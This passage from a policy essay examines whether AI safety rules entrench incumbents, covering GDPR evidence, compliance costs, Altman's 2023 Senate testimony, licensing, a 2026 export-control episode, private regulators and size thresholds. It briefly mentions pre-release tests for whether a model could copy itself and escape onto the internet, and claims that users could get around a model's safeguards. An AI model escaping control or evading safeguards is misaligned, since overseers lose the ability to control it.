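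Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen about 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites mostly kept the big vendors. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares and runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17 percent for all vendors together, from 146 to 171, and 25 percent for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. These levels are still far below 2,500, the point above which American regulators at the time called a market highly concentrated. However, the advertising market may look more competitive than it is, because a site can use several advertising vendors at once.

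This shift came from the websites' own choices, so the vendors' compliance costs are not the obvious explanation for it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have thought large vendors offered a better product or a lower legal risk. A hospital choosing an AI supplier could reason the same way. Exempting small suppliers might not help them win the hospital's business, because it could prefer a company that had passed an official test to one that never had to take it.

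By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration were back to about their earlier levels, though advertising remained 6 percent more concentrated. The harm to competition may have been temporary, or sites may have relaxed once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group of unaffected websites, so they put more weight on the sudden drop in May than on the later recovery.

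In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the rate of new launches fell by 47 percent.

Their explanation is a model of entry with a fixed cost, in which a developer launches an app if its expected revenue exceeds the cost of building it. An app that costs €10,000 to build and should earn €12,000 is worth launching. If a privacy law adds €1,500 to the cost and reduces revenue by €1,000 by restricting targeted advertising, the developer would spend €11,500 to earn €11,000, and so doesn't launch the app. A developer keeps an existing app if its remaining revenue justifies the cost of bringing it into compliance.

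Developers are poor at predicting which apps will succeed, so the apps discouraged by the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, included future hits as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the law would cut consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third. If AI startups are equally unpredictable, a rule that discourages many of them might also eliminate a future competitor to OpenAI.

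But the size of these effects is in serious doubt. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) attributes much of the decline to Google. In December 2017 the company announced that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and then removed outdated ones on an unprecedented scale. The store's total fell by 116,654 apps in a single day almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers faced the same law, held steady that spring and lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had been doing before. Janßen and colleagues had concluded that Google's policy changes came at the wrong time to explain the drop, but the Oxford critique argues that their study missed this purge. It also argues that Google's stricter review process could explain part of the fall in new launches.

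Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019, and Google's purge cannot explain their results. One in seven developers had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. When asked about difficulties in complying, 85 percent mentioned administrative burdens. These figures count developers rather than apps and leave out anyone who had already quit the business. They are good evidence that the law discouraged some small developers, but they do not support the claim that it eliminated a third of the market.

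Across the whole economy, the effects appear smaller. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews research that estimated that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent. Another study found that firms stored 26 percent less data, but their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. The review concludes that uniform duties fall hardest on small firms, and considers this better established than the size of the burden.

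The evidence from other industries involves several mechanisms. Johnson and colleagues cite studies in which restrictions on cigarette and alcohol advertising led to more concentrated markets. An advertising ban can protect famous brands even when compliance costs little, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a testing rule. Peltzman's two examples, drug approval and bank regulation, are closer comparisons because their burden comes largely from testing, documentation and specialist staff.

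The GDPR is most like a law covering every business that uses AI. It applied to an individual selling a flashlight app as well as to Google, and it restricted the use of personal data, which many business models depended on. A duty to test whether frontier models can help people make biological weapons applies to far fewer companies and does not restrict their main source of income. The GDPR findings give good reason to worry about broad AI rules but less reason to worry about a rule that covers seven developers, except that cautious customers tend to choose the biggest name.

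### Compliance and the cost of a training run

Some defenders of frontier safety rules have used cost estimates to argue that compliance adds little to the cost of competing. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a high-quality set of tests before release would cost about $235,000. That was 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million spent on training Google's Gemini and 0.3 percent of the $78 million spent on OpenAI's GPT-4. Wilson, then at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, concluded that testing was too cheap to produce regulatory capture and that the cost of training concentrated the market.

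In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander estimated that testing would cost a company at most 0.1 percent as much as training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, had budgets of $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company paying higher salaries and put the training cost at $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 percent.

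Alexander's training cost may be far too high for this purpose. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that training programs for the 2026 generation of frontier models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and forecasts $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. These figures count only the share of the chips' value that a run uses up, while a figure in the tens of billions is closer to the price of an entire data center. For a $500 million run, $25 million would be 5 percent of the cost, a real expense but probably not a decisive one for a company able to raise the rest. According to the same paper, the cost of a frontier run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so arriving a year late hurts a challenger far more than paying for tests. Salop and Scheffman counted research races among the ways to raise rivals' costs, and by that standard the incumbents' own spending is a much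 bigger barrier than any safety bill so far.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes Strange Loop Canon, argued in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that compliance spending leaves out the main burden, which is lost speed. He noted that Facebook's legal department employs roughly 2,000 of the company's 80,000 people, yet in his view it slows the business by much more than 2.5 percent. Scott Alexander answered in the comments that his 1 percent estimate already included this friction, and that adding more would count it twice. Krishnan replied that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he himself saw it as a limit on how fast an organization can move, which could be a much larger burden.

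Neither of them had a measurement, and they were arguing about whether safety rules would slow America down relative to China. The entrenchment argument holds only if friction hurts challengers more than incumbents. Krishnan's example points at least partly the other way, because coordinating lawyers, evaluators and product teams is harder in a company of 80,000 than in a company of thirty. But a startup's compliance officer may also be its chief engineer, and nobody improves the product during a week that person spends on a safety report.

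The percentages also apply only to companies that train frontier models. For a challenger with a $10 million training budget, Wilson's $235,000 would be about 2.4 percent, and Alexander's $25 million would be two and a half times the entire budget. Most challengers spend that much or less on training, so the low percentages for frontier developers are reassuring only if the rule exempts smaller ones. Alexander accepts that rules on businesses that use AI can burden small companies too heavily. He criticizes the Colorado AI Act of 2024, which as passed required schools, hospitals and businesses using AI for important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year and to notify the people affected. He warns that such duties could strangle startups and leave some markets to one big company with a good legal team. Miller disagrees with him about frontier rules but shares this fear about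 rules that reach small organizations.

### Whether incumbents seek rules in order to deter rivals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license large AI models. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro argued in Econlib that the money needed to build a model already makes it difficult to enter the market, and that capture would make it virtually impossible. They inferred Altman's motive from the benefit to OpenAI, the kind of inference that Carpenter and Moss objected to in Stigler. By that reasoning, almost any company that supported a rule it could afford to follow would be guilty of seeking capture.

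An incumbent's private statements would be better evidence, and one such document is public. On October 1, 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman emailed its board about open-source strategy. The email was disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against him, and Willison (2026) published an extract. Altman wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers and that was about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. He wanted to release it before Stability, a company known for its open image generator, or anyone else released one. He wrote that this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded".

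The email is strong evidence that OpenAI's chief executive thought about how to keep rivals from raising money, months before he asked for licensing. It makes the suspicion about his testimony more reasonable. But the plan it describes was to give a product away, which OpenAI could have done without regulation or any other help from the government. This would have lowered what rivals could earn rather than raised what they had to spend, so it resembles predatory pricing more than Salop and Scheffman's strategy. It would also have given the public a free model, but OpenAI published no new open-weight language model until August 2025.

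The email therefore supports only part of the premise about motive, because it shows that an incumbent wanted to deter challengers but not that it saw safety rules as the way to do it. Under Salop and Scheffman's condition, further evidence of that motive would be lobbying to make the rules reach rivals, such as opposition to exemptions for small companies or support for duties that extend to open models. A developer that supported strict duties for itself and an exemption for everyone smaller would give up the price rise that makes the strategy profitable, though it might still expect to gain if it thought the exemption was temporary or that official approval would win it customers.

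## Licensing and approval before release

Licensing draws the charge of regulatory capture more than any other AI rule because it can keep a new competitor out of the market. A company can pay $2 million a year for a safety report and stay in business, but it cannot sell its product if a regulator refuses it a license. Stigler's best examples of entry control, airlines and interstate trucking, were industries that needed government permission to operate.

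Licensing also requires officials to decide separately on each company or product. They can ask for another test, attach a condition or delay a reply, and each of those choices is worth money to somebody. Lobbyists have fewer occasions to ask for a favorable decision when the same duty applies to all developers.

But licenses differ in what the applicant has to show. A new airline had to persuade the Civil Aeronautics Board that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. An aircraft maker has to persuade the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) only that its aircraft is safe. Proposals for frontier AI resemble aircraft certification, so airline licensing is a poor guide to their effects. A safety regulator can still shut out challengers by working slowly or by setting standards that only incumbents can meet, but it cannot reject a company on the grounds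 that the market is full.

### The Senate hearing of May 2023

On May 16, 2023, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, he suggested that the government combine licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. Senator Lindsey Graham observed that nobody can just build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether Altman's tools should need a license too. Altman said yes, and agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take a license away. He wanted less capable models to be exempt.

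Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which reforms they would adopt if they were king or queen for a day. Altman proposed a licensing agency, audits by independent experts, and tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job and that OpenAI would be happy to recommend qualified people.

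Altman had offered to recommend people for the agency that would license his own company. This looks bad, although Kennedy had raised the subject, Altman had turned down the job himself, and Congress never created the agency. In 2023 many of the people who best understood these models worked for the companies that made them, so any agency would have had to recruit from the industry or learn from it. Altman also told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI, which removes one motive for seeking protection, though a chief executive without shares still wants the company to succeed.

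Both witnesses and senators raised the risk of capture. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported a licensing agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, warned that such an agency might only appear to act while its burdens kept out "the little players". Altman himself said one danger of an agency was rules that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said the companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked scientific expertise. Senator Josh Hawley said agencies usually get captured by the interests they are supposed to regulate, and suggested instead letting people harmed by AI sue the companies.

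Christina Montgomery of IBM told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed, though she said some AI tools might need a license. She asked Congress to regulate high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology itself. IBM was not a leader in frontier models, so it had less to gain than OpenAI from a barrier to entry in that market. Senator Mazie Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to sort the uses in advance.

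Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that he expected only a relatively small number of companies to build leading-edge models, and that he saw a benefit in having fewer to watch. Oversight is easier with fewer companies, but by Stigler's reasoning a small group can also organize more easily to influence its regulators.

### The case for a license and the objections to it

Two months after the hearing, Anderljung and colleagues, including employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a fuller case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They defended it only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests potential for large-scale harm and other rules look inadequate. They conceded that licensing the models available at the time could burden developers out of proportion to the danger.

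Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a license to release a model from a license to develop one. Release licenses are closer to what other high-risk industries already have. But someone can steal or leak a model before release, so they thought development licenses might be a useful complement. Development licenses are more open to capture because nobody can test a model before it is trained. Officials have to judge the applicant's security, staff and past conduct instead, and a new company has little record to show.

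In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, doubted that the government had the expertise or the agreed technical standards to run a licensing scheme, and warned that such a scheme could protect incumbents from competition. A regulator without its own standards would have to borrow them from the companies it licensed. Governments have partly addressed the lack of expertise. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposes a central AI regulator, accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the British and American AI safety institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable staff. Standards have developed more slowly, as the events of June 2026 showed.

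The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing could not contain the technology, because training keeps getting cheaper and more people can build a capable model without permission. They argued that concentrating AI in a few companies would also make society more fragile, since a flaw in one widely used model would be present everywhere that model was used. They preferred to strengthen defenses against misuse.

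Supporters can reply that a license would gain time. Ball estimates that a capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $500 million to produce today would cost $50 million in a year and $5 million in two. Supervising only the frontier would therefore give the government a year or two of warning before many other people have the same capabilities. The warning is worth the burden only if somebody uses it to fix vulnerable software or prepare for biological attacks, the same defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted.

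Other critics questioned the companies' motives. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared the chief executives to the bootleggers in Yandle's story, saying they wanted a cartel of government-approved suppliers that startups and open-source projects could not challenge. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, of attempting regulatory capture, and warned that a small number of companies would end up controlling AI. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were stoking fears of extinction because they did not want to compete with open source.

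Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger, so the fear was not simply a corporate invention, although companies could still exploit it. The accusers had interests too, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and Meta was giving away its models' weights. LeCun's prediction about control, however, does not depend on anyone's motive. It would be most likely to come true if small developers needed a license or if no open-weight model could get one.

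### Aviation, stockbrokers and the DMV

Amodei did not ask for mandatory approval in 2023 or 2024 because, he now says, the form of the risks was still unclear, and a law written then might have imposed pointless requirements while missing the real dangers. Anthropic backed transparency laws instead. By June 2026 he considered the risks evident, mainly because Anthropic's Mythos model had proved so good at finding ways to attack computer systems, and he proposed regulation modeled on the FAA. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release, but only because of the four dangers he listed, and the law would have to guard against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Either an agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects could do the testing.

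A regulator could not reverse the release of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. It would have to be surer of an open model before approving it, or accept that its approval is final. Amodei has said he wants rules that leave room for open weights, but the essay does not explain how an aviation-style regulator would handle them.

Sacks's "DMV for AI" is an objection to delay more than to favoritism, since drivers don't compete with one another and aren't accused of capturing the office that licenses them. The wait for approval would depend largely on what counts as a new model. If each of the seven frontier developers that Sexton counted released four models a year, and a team needed three weeks to test each one, two teams could do the 84 weeks of work in a year. But Ball notes that developers now change their models' weights almost weekly. Testing every weekly update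 would take 1,092 weeks of work a year, which would require 21 teams.

Amodei makes an argument much like Sacks's about medicine. He writes that a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and that a flood of drugs discovered by AI would jam the system. He says he worries more about missing risks when it comes to AI itself, but more about delay when it comes to its products. That judgment about where the larger danger lies gives no reason to expect an AI regulator to work faster than a drug regulator.

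Sacks also argues that approval would handicap the United States against China, which he expects to reject the same constraints. Kahn answers that some Chinese rules, such as those on labeling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. Hadfield and Clark, whose proposal for private regulators is described below, cite a Chinese technical standard that requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The standard shows that China will put testing burdens on its own developers. But much of China's AI regulation concerns political content, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would hold back a model over cyberattacks or biological weapons.

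Hassabis proposed a less governmental approach in an essay in the summer of 2026. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes his proposal as a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The largest companies therefore disagree about whether a regulator would help them, which counts against any account in which incumbents act together.

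### Liability as the alternative

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval process. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to any approval process that would supersede product liability. Hawley had made a similar suggestion in 2023.

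Liability is less prone to capture because there is no agency to staff or befriend, and a different judge and jury may hear each case. Ball observes that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money, which in AI will often be a frontier developer. The burden would then fall first on incumbents, whereas fixed compliance costs weigh most on smaller firms.

But Ball also thinks that liability is a poor way to govern frontier development. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so other companies learn little from them, and only about half of the compensation reaches the victims. Judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. Ball expects that open-weight developers would in practice be liable however careful they were, because a lawyer could always point to a safeguard that a closed model has and an open one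 lacks.

Liability is also weakest against the largest harms. A startup with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, whether its model causes $10 million of damage or $10 billion. Companies can also lobby legislators for caps on damages or immunity from certain suits. Governments can use both liability and regulation. From December 9, 2026, the EU will apply strict product liability to standalone software, so an injured person will not have to prove carelessness, and the AI Act's duties will continue to apply.

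### The order that took two models offline

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invited developers to give the government access to new frontier models before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized mandatory licensing or preclearance. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

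Export controls usually restrict what a company may send abroad. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, explains that the controls on two Anthropic models, including Fable, also barred foreign nationals living in the United States from using them. Anthropic found this too complex to enforce user by user, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to Londoño, another private company had claimed that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and the government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation. Anthropic said that officials had tested Fable beforehand and assured the company it was safe. After weeks of private talks, Fable returned with tighter safeguards.

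On June 26 OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and Altman said publicly that the government had requested this. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute. The government decided when a company could release a model and who could use it first, and its treatment of Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused. The center is left-leaning, but Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, also calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise".

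The label describes the practical effect better than the legal position. No statute barred OpenAI from launching on June 26, and the company may have had its own reasons to cooperate over a model with strong hacking skills. Two cases in one month do not establish a permanent system. But a developer planning a release has to consider what the government did to Anthropic. Unlike an applicant for an ordinary license, it cannot look up the standard it must meet, because the administration declined to publish the framework it reportedly completed in August.

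### Case-by-case discretion or a written rule

Londoño argues that the informal system may be worse than the "FDA for AI" that Cato has long opposed. An agency created by Congress would have to tie its decisions to specific risks and publish its reasons, and companies could appeal. In June 2026 Anthropic had to negotiate instead, which it could do with tens of billions of dollars in revenue and access to senior officials. A startup in the same position might not have found anyone to call.

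Conner writes that a president with such a power could hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access before an election. He does not claim that these abuses have happened, and he grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

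The two-part test for capture, which requires harm to the public and industry influence as its cause, is hard to apply to the June order. The order hurt an incumbent, which does not fit the theory that incumbents obtain regulation to protect themselves. Another company supplied the complaint, but nobody outside the government can tell how much it mattered or whether the restriction prevented any harm, and this secrecy makes favoritism easier to arrange and harder to prove.

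Written rules are also vulnerable, because an industry can concentrate its lobbying on the drafting and then benefit for years. The June restrictions lasted weeks, while the Civil Aeronautics Board kept new trunk airlines out for decades under a statute. But that statute let the board choose airlines at its discretion. A law that let officials block any model posing "unacceptable risk", without published tests or a deadline, would repeat that mistake even if Congress passed it openly.

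Case-by-case discretion is therefore more open to capture than a specific rule, because a well-connected company can seek a favor at every release and outsiders are unlikely to notice. But discretion responds better to a danger that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. A temporary emergency power of the kind Conner proposes would keep that advantage while limiting how long a bad decision could last.

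### Who could capture the regulator

Developers could influence a single federal agency through the information it needs from them and the jobs they offer its staff, and Ball expects professions threatened by AI to lobby it too. A president could influence it through appointments. Congress could weaken it by underfunding it, which would suit companies that want a regulator in name only. Ball's example of underfunding is the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties supported the controls, yet in 2025 the bureau was still short of money and using outdated computer systems.

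The members of a self-regulatory body are the most obvious candidates to capture it. They know the technology and can update standards quickly, but they could write standards that fit their own practices and burden newcomers, or standards that burden nobody. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA works only because it enforces laws that Congress passed and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Even with those laws and that supervision, the advocacy group Better Markets doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An AI equivalent would start without comparable laws or a supervising agency. FINRA also oversees thousands of firms, so no single one dominates it, while a frontier AI body might have seven members and could be crippled if one or two left.

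In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose making private regulators compete. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the result it wants, such as high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make biological weapons, and license several regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each developer would have to hire one of them and could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. The government would audit their results and could suspend or revoke their licenses, which should keep them from competing on leniency.

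A private regulator may want to please the companies that pay it. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger, citing the credit-rating agencies that misjudged risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak FAA oversight that preceded two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. They also concede that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators, and there are not many more than that at the frontier. With five regulators and seven developers, most regulators would have one or two clients, and losing one could eliminate half or all of their income. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could more easily supervise five or ten regulators than a thousand companies, but for frontier AI there would be about as many regulators as developers. Regulators would earn more by selling the same service in many countries, but this would not add many frontier developers.

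Ball adapts this plan by making it voluntary. A developer certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with its models, unless it had been reckless, grossly negligent or deceitful. This protection would give developers a reason to join. It could also favor incumbents, because a startup that could not afford certification would still face lawsuits that its larger competitors were protected from. Ball hopes that cheaper certifiers would appear for startups and open-weight developers.

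To keep developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But the penalty may be too severe to use. If one certifier covered OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, revoking its license would expose all three to lawsuits at once, and a government unwilling to do that would leave the careless certifier in business.

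## The case for exempting models below a threshold

On May 22, 2023, six days after Altman testified, he and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published *Governance of superintelligence*. It proposed that an international authority oversee AI far more capable than human experts, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The authority could inspect and audit any project above a set level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, and restrict the release of the project's systems.

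The founders also said the authority should let companies and open-source projects develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without licenses or audits, which they called burdensome. They thought the systems of 2023 carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and feared that applying the same standards to much weaker systems would draw attention away from the dangerous ones.

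Both of these reasons concern safety, but Altman has made the argument about competition elsewhere. According to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, he told the interviewer Bari Weiss that he wanted rules only for new and untested work at the frontier, and that regulation reducing competition in AI is "a very bad thing".

### How the argument works

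An exemption makes sense only if the most serious risks come from the most capable models. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, is built on this premise. It argues that highly capable general-purpose models can acquire dangerous abilities that their developers did not expect, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities then spread. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most computation, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first. A government could therefore set a threshold between one generation and the next, for instance above GPT-4 and below GPT-5, and test every model above it for dangerous abilities.

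Regulators also need some way to recognize these models. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using training compute only as a filter that triggers closer examination, because compute does not track every risk or precisely indicate how harmful a model may be. Regulators could instead use capability tests or company size, and the case for an exemption needs only one method that works well enough.

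The third premise is that duties on everyone else would greatly harm competition and research. Investors at Andreessen Horowitz argued in The Wall Street Journal that onerous rules fall hardest on startups, academics and hobbyists. They have a financial interest in startups, but their point about academics and hobbyists doesn't depend on it. A university group that gives its model away has no sales revenue to pay a compliance officer.

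Suppose seven frontier developers and 500 smaller ones would each spend $2 million a year on a testing rule. Covering everyone would cost $1.014 billion a year, and covering only the seven would cost $14 million. If frontier models account for 95 percent of the harm the rule would prevent, exempting the smaller developers gives up 5 percent of the benefit and saves almost 99 percent of the cost. If smaller models account for 40 percent of the harm, the exemption gives up 40 percent of the benefit and is much harder to defend. The case for the exemption therefore depends on how much of the harm comes from models below the threshold, which nobody has measured.

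### What an incumbent gains when its rivals are exempt

Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, used the theory of raising rivals' costs to explain why Altman welcomed licensing in 2023. In that theory, an incumbent is sure to gain from a rule when

price rise × units sold > the incumbent's added cost

Exempted rivals have the same costs as before and no reason to leave the market, so the price doesn't change. In the earlier example, the incumbent sold 100 units and the rule added 50 to its costs. With no price increase, the left side is 0 × 100 = 0, so the incumbent is 50 worse off.

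The incumbent usually loses profit even if it raises its price. Suppose it earned 1 on each of 100 units before the rule, and the rule adds 0.50 to the cost of each unit. If it keeps its price, it earns 50. If it charges 0.50 more and loses a fifth of its customers to exempt rivals, it earns 80. It could have charged the same price at a lower cost without the rule, so its profit must fall if its rivals behave as before. Rivals might also raise their prices slightly, which would reduce the loss but would not normally reverse it.

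But the result applies only to rivals below the threshold, and an incumbent also competes with companies above it. If a law required every frontier developer to do what Anthropic already does, Anthropic would pay almost nothing, while a developer without comparable safety staff would have to hire them. If xAI is the exception among the leading companies, as the commenter on Strange Loop Canon suspected, it would pay the most. An exemption for small companies addresses a startup's complaint about such a law but not xAI's. It also does not remove the advantage that official approval may bring with cautious customers such as hospitals.

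### The developers' statements of 2026

Amodei replied to the investor Gavin Baker in a post on X, which Ma (2026) dates to August 15 in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. Amodei wrote that people in Silicon Valley treat regulation, capture and concentrated power as the same thing and underrate how fair institutions can spread power. He drew a comparison with formal courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does.

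He then gave four examples of proposals that slow frontier companies and help their smaller competitors. SB 53, the California law now in effect, has a $500 million threshold, and SB 1047, the vetoed bill, had a lower one, to which Anthropic objected. Anthropic has also urged the White House and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that examines AI models, to adopt testing that is more rigorous for frontier models than for others. The last example was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026 in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic wants the best models slowed and the companies that trail them left free to catch up.

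Some of his examples support him better than others. He said that both California measures "completely exempt" companies below the line, but under SB 53 a company with less revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold still has some duties. Lighter tests for weaker models are not an exemption either, and they can burden a small company more even if they cost it less. If a frontier test costs $5 million and an ordinary one $1 million, the frontier test would take less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's revenue, which is running at $65 billion a year, while the ordinary test would take 2 percent of the revenue of a challenger with $50 million in sales.

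Pacing is the strongest example, because it would shrink a leader's lead. A company eight months ahead that has to wait three months before its next training run is only five months ahead when it starts, provided the others keep working. Leaders could also benefit from a shared delay, since the cost of a frontier run has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. Putting off the step from a $500 million run to a $1.75 billion one would save each of them a great deal of money, which is the kind of benefit a cartel provides. But they could benefit only until someone caught up, so leaving the companies behind them free to keep working would stop a slowdown from protecting the leaders. A pacing law that also held those companies back would deserve Sacks's description of it as a cartel.

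On September 9, OpenAI published its own statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the requirements should apply to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and not to startups, small developers or researchers far from the frontier. He warned against weakening competition, "entrenching incumbents" and turning frontier policy into open-weights policy under another name.

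This exemption resembles the one from 2023, but it no longer spares every existing model. In 2023 OpenAI's founders wanted audits for future systems and thought ordinary measures were appropriate for existing ones. By 2026 the company supported the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover models already on the market, including its own. If those laws spare smaller firms as intended, OpenAI is accepting compliance costs without a price rise to offset them. That is evidence against the claim that it wants safety rules in order to burden startups, but it is weak evidence about what the company expects to gain against other frontier developers.

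### Harm from models below the line

Small and specialized models also do harm. A program that makes fake nude pictures of a classmate needs a tiny fraction of the computation that a frontier language model does, and a system that unfairly rejects job applicants may be a simple statistical formula. Governor Gavin Newsom cited the danger of smaller, specialized models as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. On this view, a law that covers only frontier models fails to protect most of the people AI is hurting now.

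Supporters of the exemption can answer that it covers only frontier duties, such as safety plans, dangerous-capability tests and approval before release. A small developer would still have to obey the laws on fraud, discrimination, privacy and defective products. Altman made this distinction in his May 2023 testimony, saying he did not want to slow down startups or open-source efforts but adding, "We still need them to comply with things" (Fortune, 2023). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, jokes that a sandwich shop in San Francisco faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though Kahn notes that California's frontier law has made this less true. Hygiene rules apply to the shop because it serves food, however few sandwiches it sells.

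Policy writers call such rules use-based, as opposed to model-based. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper on frontier regulation gives SB 1047 as its example of a model-based rule and HB 1709, a Texas bill, as its example of a use-based one. Two California bills that Lehane endorsed in September show how rules other than frontier duties can deal with harm from small models. AB 1864 would make companies that manufacture DNA to order follow federal screening standards, whether or not they train models. A terrorist who got a recipe from a small, exempt model would still have to buy the ingredients. SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use, since a chatbot can harm a child whether or not a frontier developer made it.

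But SB 1119 would also bring back the cost problem. OpenAI's founders had called audits, among other mechanisms, burdensome for small developers, and a startup whose only product is a companion chatbot would have to pay for them unless lawmakers exempted it separately. Lehane wrote that the bill builds on youth-safety measures that OpenAI has already put into its products. OpenAI would therefore have much less left to do than its smaller rivals. The bill may well be worth its cost, but a developer can sincerely support an exemption from frontier duties and still gain an advantage from another law.

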